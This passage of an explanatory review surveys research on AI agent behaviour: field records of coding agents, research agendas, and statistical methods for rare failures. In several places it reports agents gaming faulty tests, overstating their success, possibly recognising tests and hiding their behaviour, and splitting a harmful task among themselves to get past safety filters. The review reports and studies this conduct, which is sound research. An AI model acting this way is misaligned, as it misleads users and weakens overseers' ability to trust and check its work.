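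The comparisons within the data are also confounded. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits where the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. Developers choose when to leave everything to an agent, and may do so on different kinds of project. The overall rate is 0.13, so the agent-written commits can hold only a few percent of all the lines, although they account for 41 percent of sessions. The human commits must therefore be much larger on average, and might include bulk material, such as copied libraries, in which the scanner finds few vulnerabilities.

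### Private records of deployed agents

Companies have far more data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Claude. The researchers estimated that 73 percent of the calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8 percent were irreversible. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted work stretches in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people.

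Anthropic holds the records. To protect customers' privacy, even its own researchers could not inspect them by hand, and Claude classified them. An outside team therefore can't draw the same sample, correct a wrong label or try another definition. It could collect records from its own users, but those users would be different people with different tasks.

The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, so an agent that makes 500 small edits counts 500 times as much as one that finishes its job in a single call. For customers' agents, the researchers saw each call without the rest of the session, so they could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. They believe many of the riskiest calls came from tests.

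Trends over time reflect several causes at once. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the longest stretches of work became somewhat shorter. New users interrupted the agent in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users may have learned to step in more often, or the people who kept using the agent may have been different from the start.

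### Where the findings agree and clash

Both kinds of field data show that most stretches of agent work are short and a few are very long. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's records and about 20 seconds in SWE-chat. Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, but in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, the agent asked in about 3 percent of turns and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent. The difference might come from the users, the period, the product version or how each team counted pauses. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing its counting program, which Baumann and colleagues could run on the public sessions without Anthropic having to release private records.

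Experiments and field data can give very different rates of misbehavior without contradicting each other. Vaid found that agents cheated 96 percent of the time once they had a faulty test and an accepted example in front of them. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research group Transluce reports severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions. If one real session in 50 put an agent in the position Vaid studied, the same tendency would produce cheating in only 1.9 percent of sessions. An experiment can't show how common that situation is, and field records rarely show what the agent would have done without it.

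The results for Claude Opus 5.5 conflict more directly. It followed the rule every time in Vaid's experiment but cheated in about 30 percent of attempts on a set of tasks that peralice's team is developing to tempt models to cheat. The tasks differ, and how strongly the model suspected it was being tested may have differed too, so neither result is a reliable estimate of how often it cheats in real work.

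OpenAI's simulation combines some strengths of both designs. The tasks came from real work, and both models continued the same conversations, so differences between users cannot explain why GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The tool responses were artificial, though. When a judge model was asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time. A rate of 50 percent would mean that it could not tell them apart. The conversations belong to OpenAI, so an outside team can't rerun the comparison, but it could apply the same method to public sessions such as those in SWE-chat.

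## Research agendas: the open questions that scientists have named

Experiments on agents usually answer narrow questions, such as whether a particular model copies a teammate's cheat. Several groups have published research agendas listing the broader questions they want such experiments to answer. The lists overlap, but the groups chose their questions in different ways, which affects how significant the overlap is.

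### Five agendas

The oldest agenda predates language-model agents. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Machine behaviour* (2019) that scientists should study AI systems as biologists study animals, by observing them and experimenting on them. At the time, most people who studied these systems had also built them, and few had training in behavioural experiments. According to Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan gathered 22 colleagues from fields including robotics, sociology and evolutionary biology.

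"Machine behaviour" (Rahwan et al., 2019) adapts four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour. For a coding agent that deletes the tests its program fails, *mechanism* is what triggers the deletion, and *development* is how training produced the habit. *Function* is what keeps the habit in use (perhaps users accept the code sooner), and *evolution* is how it carried over from earlier models and software. Researchers can ask each question about one machine, a group of machines, or machines and people together.

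*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on language-model agents and proposes six research directions. These include measuring how unpredictable an agent is, finding warning signs of serious failures, and using simulated societies to test theories about people. The paper cites Rahwan and colleagues as a foundation, so agreement between the two agendas is not independent.

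Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon, gives a personal list of open questions in Amazon Science's *Scientific frontiers of agentic AI*. He asks how agents will bargain, what language they will use with one another, how much they can share about their users without revealing private facts, and how users can tell them about habits that seem too obvious to state. He expects about half of his list to be wrong.

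The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for grant proposals, *The Science of Agent Networks*, lists five kinds of work on populations of agents that the foundation would like to fund.

The broadest agenda is the International Programme on AI Evaluation's *Open Problems in AI Evaluation*, from December 2026. It lists 39 problems in seven categories adapted from research on how scientists perform, communicate, verify, assess and reward their work. Human experts started from these categories and then chose the problems. *100 concrete projects and open problems in evals* takes the opposite approach, compiling suggestions collected over four months from more than 20 experts, some of them at AI companies, and it shows what practitioners want to work on next. Starting from categories can reveal problems that nobody is working on, but the result still depends on which experts choose the problems.

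Six questions about agents recur in the five agendas.

| Question | Who raises it |
|---|---|
| Do agents have stable dispositions? | Rahwan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Cooperative AI Foundation, International Programme on AI Evaluation |
| Does success on tested tasks predict success on new ones? | Rahwan and colleagues, International Programme on AI Evaluation |
| How can researchers estimate rare failures? | Zhang and colleagues (as warning signs), International Programme on AI Evaluation |
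| When does a group act in ways its members do not? | All five |
| Does behaviour under test match behaviour in use? | Zhang and colleagues, International Programme on AI Evaluation |
| Do findings about one model hold for its successor? | Rahwan and colleagues, International Programme on AI Evaluation |

### Dispositions and their units

A disposition, or *propensity*, is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as avoiding risks. More of a capability normally helps, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, built a scale on this idea. They described seven levels of each propensity, from −3 to +3, and had GPT-4.1 estimate the range of levels at which a model would answer a given question well. If that range runs from $b_l$ to $b_u$ and has half-width $r$, a model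 with propensity $\theta$ succeeds with probability

$$P = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $a$ sets how steeply success falls near the limits.

One question offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff. The acceptable range on the risk aversion scale runs from −3 to 1, because only an extremely reckless model would choose the $500 gamble, while a slightly cautious one would choose the certain $10. With $a$ = 1, a model at −1 always answers correctly, a model at +1 answers correctly 54 percent of the time, and a model at +2 does so 17 percent of the time.

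*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes prompting models from six families to lean one way or the other on four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red or blue, and readiness to answer without knowing. The paper's scale detected these shifts, and estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Considering propensities alongside capabilities also improved predictions of success. It helped on benchmarks such as TimeQA and MentalQA, where half the questions have no answer in the accompanying passage and a model that tends to answer anyway will often be wrong.

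These experiments provide a unit, but they don't show that agents have stable dispositions. The questions were multiple choice, and the researchers had induced the tendencies with prompts. If a model is told to be cautious and is cautious in two tests, that shows only that it follows instructions. Without the instruction, it might be cautious with money and careless with files.

Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring unpredictability instead, and ask whether researchers could define a "behavioral entropy". One candidate is Shannon's formula, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, where the $p$ are the probabilities of the agent's possible actions. An agent that asks permission before half of its deletions scores 1 bit. One that asks before nine in ten scores 0.47, but so does one that asks before only one in ten, so the measure shows how predictable an agent is but not whether it usually asks. Researchers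 would also have to calculate it separately for each kind of situation. An agent that always asks before deleting a file and never before editing one is perfectly predictable, yet it would score 1 bit if they pooled equal numbers of both.

Researchers could convincingly show that an agent has a stable disposition by estimating it in one set of situations and using that estimate to predict what the same agent does in a different set, weeks later and in another scaffold. They would need to put many agents through the same varied situations several times. If each agent's behavior varies more between situations than it differs from other agents' behavior, a single number for "caution" would be of little use. The consistency metrics of Rabanser and colleagues don't settle whether dispositions hold across situations, because they compare attempts at the same task.

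### From tested tasks to new ones

The Stanford AIMS Lab has designed a contest around the second question. Entrants submit a program that estimates the chance that a given AI system will answer a given item correctly. The program receives descriptions of the system and the item but can't run the system. The items come from benchmarks in a private pool, so entrants can't fit their programs to them.

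The program would succeed if it beat a simple baseline by a clear margin on benchmarks that were not used to build it. For example, the hypothetical agent from the statistical examples solves 40 percent of its tasks. Predicting a 40 percent chance of success for every task gives a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.24. Predicting each task's true chance of success gives 0.10, and no method can do better on average because the remaining error is due to chance. A program that scored 0.17 would therefore achieve half of the possible improvement over the baseline.

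A program might forecast well mainly by learning an uninteresting pattern, such as that newer systems score higher, which would not help anyone decide whether a particular agent can do a new kind of work. To detect this, the organisers could check accuracy among systems released at about the same time. Long agent tasks are harder to analyse. A separate call for research from the Stanford AIMS Lab lists valid statistics for *path-dependent* observations, where early steps shape later ones, as an open challenge.

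### How many clean runs rule out a rare failure

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in each run, independently. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

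This *rule of three* became well known in medicine. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no complications does not show that the risk is zero. The table shows how many clean runs it takes to rule out a given rate, and what they would cost at $1.84 each, the average price of an attempt on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

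| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 299 | $550 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $5,500 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | $55,000 |
| Above 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | $5.5 million |

Even a good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the 1 in 10,000 limit, it has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. Exactly one failure raises the upper bound on its failure rate to 1.6 in 10,000, which is over the limit.

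*Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to an agent that handles customer conversations, on the conditions that the team fixes $n$ in advance and that future tasks come from the same mix as the tested ones. The runs must also be independent. Suppose a team runs 300 tasks 100 times each and sees no failures in 30,000 runs. If the agent's failures are pure chance, the bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If they depend entirely on the task, the 99 repeats of each task add no information, and the bound for new tasks is 1 in 100.

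Researchers can estimate the rate of a rare failure with fewer runs by making failures more common and then correcting for it. In *importance sampling*, they run an altered model that fails more often, and divide each failure's weight by how many times likelier the altered model was to produce it. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs of the original model and 1 in 10 runs of the altered one. About 100 of 1,000 altered runs will fail. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. For an agent, the probabilities of the environment's responses cancel out of the calculation if the environment responds to the same actions in the same way for both models.

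*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses this approach for a fixed prompt and explains how it can go wrong. If the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original produces, the rare run with that failure gets an enormous weight. Most estimates will then be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high. The problem probably gets worse with long trajectories, because the weight is a product over every token the model wrote. Researchers also need the model's token probabilities, which many providers don't reveal.

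Another method divides the route to a failure into stages. If each of four stages has a 1 in 10 chance of being reached from the one before, the failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a few hundred runs per stage give a rough estimate of it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tests such a method on outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some of the tests use a one-layer model, which is far smaller than the models in today's agents.

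Evaluators of dangerous capabilities already split a task, such as an agent setting up its own servers, into milestones and start the agent at each one from a prepared state. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how likely an agent could still be to complete the whole task after failing every milestone test. Suppose it fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5 percent confidence, it could still pass each one 8.8 percent of the time, and all four in a row 0.006 percent of the time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of completing the task stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts at single milestones. If it keeps its progress after a failure, its chance stays below 1 percent for only 10 attempts.

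The calculation assumes that the agent's chances in real use are never higher than in the prepared states, whatever has happened before, and the test can't check this. For example, an agent might complete a two-step task in one campaign out of ten because some early choice gives it the right approach for both steps. Tests from fresh states would show a 10 percent chance at each step. Multiplying these gives 1 percent, but the agent would complete the task 10 percent of the time.

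### When a group differs from its members

A *group effect* is the part of a group's behaviour that its members' individual behaviour doesn't predict. For example, if ten agents each break a rule in 2 percent of runs, at least one will break it 18 percent of the time even if they never communicate, so only a departure from that rate would be a group effect. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund formal definitions of "collective agency" that researchers can apply in realistic settings. It says existing proposals need too many observations and experiments, or rely on abstractions that are hard to put into practice.

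The foundation is also interested in *phase transitions*, where a small change in individuals produces a large change in the group. To see how this could happen, suppose six other agents see each act of cheating and each copies it with probability $c$, so that one act causes $6c$ new ones on average. If $c$ is 0.10, one act leads to 2.5 in total, counting the original. At 0.15 the total is 10, and above one in six, cheating can spread through much of the network. This model ignores overlap between neighbours, but it shows why tests of single agents may not be enough. Cheating dies out at a copying rate of 15 percent but can spread widely at 18 percent, and telling those two rates apart takes about 2,400 attempts at each.

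To look for such effects, researchers could first measure how single agents respond to controlled messages, then publish a prediction for groups and test it on many separate groups of different sizes. Each group counts as one observation, so Vaid's twelve networks were too few to support many conclusions. Some group abilities need a different comparison. In one of the foundation's examples, agents split up a harmful task so that each part gets past the safety filter of the agent doing it. A fair test would give a single agent the same total number of tokens, to check whether the group succeeded only because it had more resources.

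Kearns is interested in how agents bargain. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Perfectly rational players would settle on an offer of one cent, but people usually offer $3 to $5 and often reject less. Kearns reports that language models matched the human results almost exactly in an early experiment. He therefore suggests starting from behavioural economics, which studies what people actually do, instead of from theories of perfect rationality. The match is weak evidence, though, because the game is famous and the models' training data probably includes discussions of it, so games with newly invented rules would be a better test.

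### Behaviour in tests and in use

The International Programme on AI Evaluation lists two related problems. Systems may recognise tests and hide how they would otherwise behave, and there is a gap between evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. To find out whether an agent behaves differently in tests, researchers need to measure how often the same agent shows a given behaviour in tests and in real use, on tasks similar enough that they can't explain the difference.

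A company could draw a random sample of real sessions, rebuild them as tests, and have the same graders judge both versions without knowing which is which. If an agent breaks a rule in 2 percent of real sessions and 1 percent of tests, the company would need about 2,300 of each to detect the difference reliably. Hsu and Arnesen made this kind of comparison at OpenAI, and their models behaved worse in tests than in real sessions. Other companies would have to repeat it before anyone could call that a general pattern.

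Outsiders rarely have the records needed for such a study. Rahwan and colleagues warned in 2019 that probing commercial systems from outside, for instance with fake user accounts, may violate the terms of service and expose researchers to lawsuits. The International Programme lists limited access as a separate open problem.

### From one model to the next

Rahwan and colleagues noted that a software update can spread a new behaviour to millions of machines at once, whereas an animal passes on its traits only to its offspring. Even a careful study of one model may therefore describe something that nobody uses a year later. It is unclear which findings will also apply to later models. A finding about how people use agents might last longer than one about a single model's tendency to cheat.

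Researchers could test this by writing down, before each release, which earlier findings they expect to hold, and then rerunning the same experiments on the new model. But new models are released much less often than experiments can be run. If a finding has held for all five successors so far, the exact version of the rule of three still allows a chance as high as 45 percent that it will fail for the next one. Getting that limit below 5 percent would take 59 successors. One team can't wait that long, but many teams could pool different findings from different model families and estimate how often each type of finding holds. They would also need access to the old model to check that a changed result comes from the new model and not from changes in the test.

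### Studying behaviour or mechanisms

Zhang and colleagues contrast their approach with a "model-centric" one that explains AI systems through their architecture, weights and training. They argue that behaviour also depends on tools, memory, other agents and past events, so studying the model alone is like studying a brain to explain how a person acts around other people. Behavioural experiments also work on closed models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

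The case for studying a model's internal activity is that behavioural tests cover only the situations that someone thought to create. They can also miss that a model has recognised a test, which its internal activity might reveal. Rahwan and colleagues add that scientists can take apart and modify an AI system far more easily than an animal, but caution that even full access to the code may not be enough to predict what a system will do.

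Neither agenda treats behavioural experiments and the study of a model's internal activity as mutually exclusive. But the two approaches compete for money and time, so it would be useful to compare how well each predicts behaviour in situations that neither has tested. Two teams could study the same model with public weights, one using each approach, and register their predictions for new tasks designed by a third team. If the internal evidence improved on behavioural predictions mainly when the model treats a task as a likely test, researchers would know to concentrate internal study on those cases.

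### Psychology or safety engineering

Researchers who borrow from psychology try to measure hidden traits and use them to predict behaviour in new situations, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do. They also borrow psychology's reforms. *Reality Check* (2025) points to preregistration and open-science standards, which the behavioural sciences adopted after many published findings failed to replicate. Researchers who borrow from safety engineering define a failure and the conditions of use, then calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The rule of three and the milestone calculations are part of this approach.

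Both sets of methods rest on assumptions that may not hold for agents. Psychologists developed their tests for people, and a model can give humanlike answers to a personality questionnaire for reasons unrelated to how it acts. Rahwan and colleagues warn against treating machines too much like people or animals, since machine behaviour may differ in kind. Engineers often make a system safer by adding a backup. If two components fail independently, each once in 1,000 uses, both fail together once in a million. But two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake on the same input, which could leave the joint rate close to 1 in 1,000.

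The choice depends on the decision at hand. A firm that wants an agent for one well-defined job can specify what counts as failure and use engineering methods. A company that releases a general-purpose model can't list every use in advance, so it needs some way to generalise from the uses it has tested. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) describes a field divided into schools that often develop in isolation and use conflicting terms. The research agenda of Schmidt Sciences, a funder, compares misaligned AI to problems in control theory, economics and contract law, where the parties also can't write down every case in advance.

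### Who sets the agenda

Researchers increasingly use AI to choose and carry out their studies. The International Programme on AI Evaluation warns that this is especially risky when the studies are about AI itself, because researchers may neglect problems that AI systems miss and focus too much on those the systems easily detect. It calls this "AI-mediated drift" and says people should keep control of research priorities. It also says the urgent needs of leading AI companies should not be the main source of research questions.

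The programme has set up a public website where researchers can propose questions, rank them and record who is working on each. One aim is to measure how much AI influences the choice of topics without researchers noticing. Such influence is plausible, but so far no measurement of it has been published. Human experts have blind spots too, and an AI system that draws on work from psychology, engineering and economics might identify connections that specialists in each field miss.

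Panels of experts could list open problems with and without AI assistance, and other experts could rate the importance of those problems without knowing which lists were AI-assisted. If the assisted lists resembled one another more closely than the unassisted lists did, that would be evidence of drift. The ratings would show whether the narrowing did any harm, although only later research can confirm which problems were worth the effort.

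Government institutes have suggested a more practical way to choose. A network on AI measurement, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Kenya, met in Seoul in 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French member's advice for evaluators with limited resources. The French member advises them to ask first which decision a study will inform and which results would change that decision, then to start with light tests and go deeper only where those find something. This approach suits an institute that has to advise on a release next month, but it would rarely favour the slower work on dispositions or successive models, because those studies may take years to change any particular decision.
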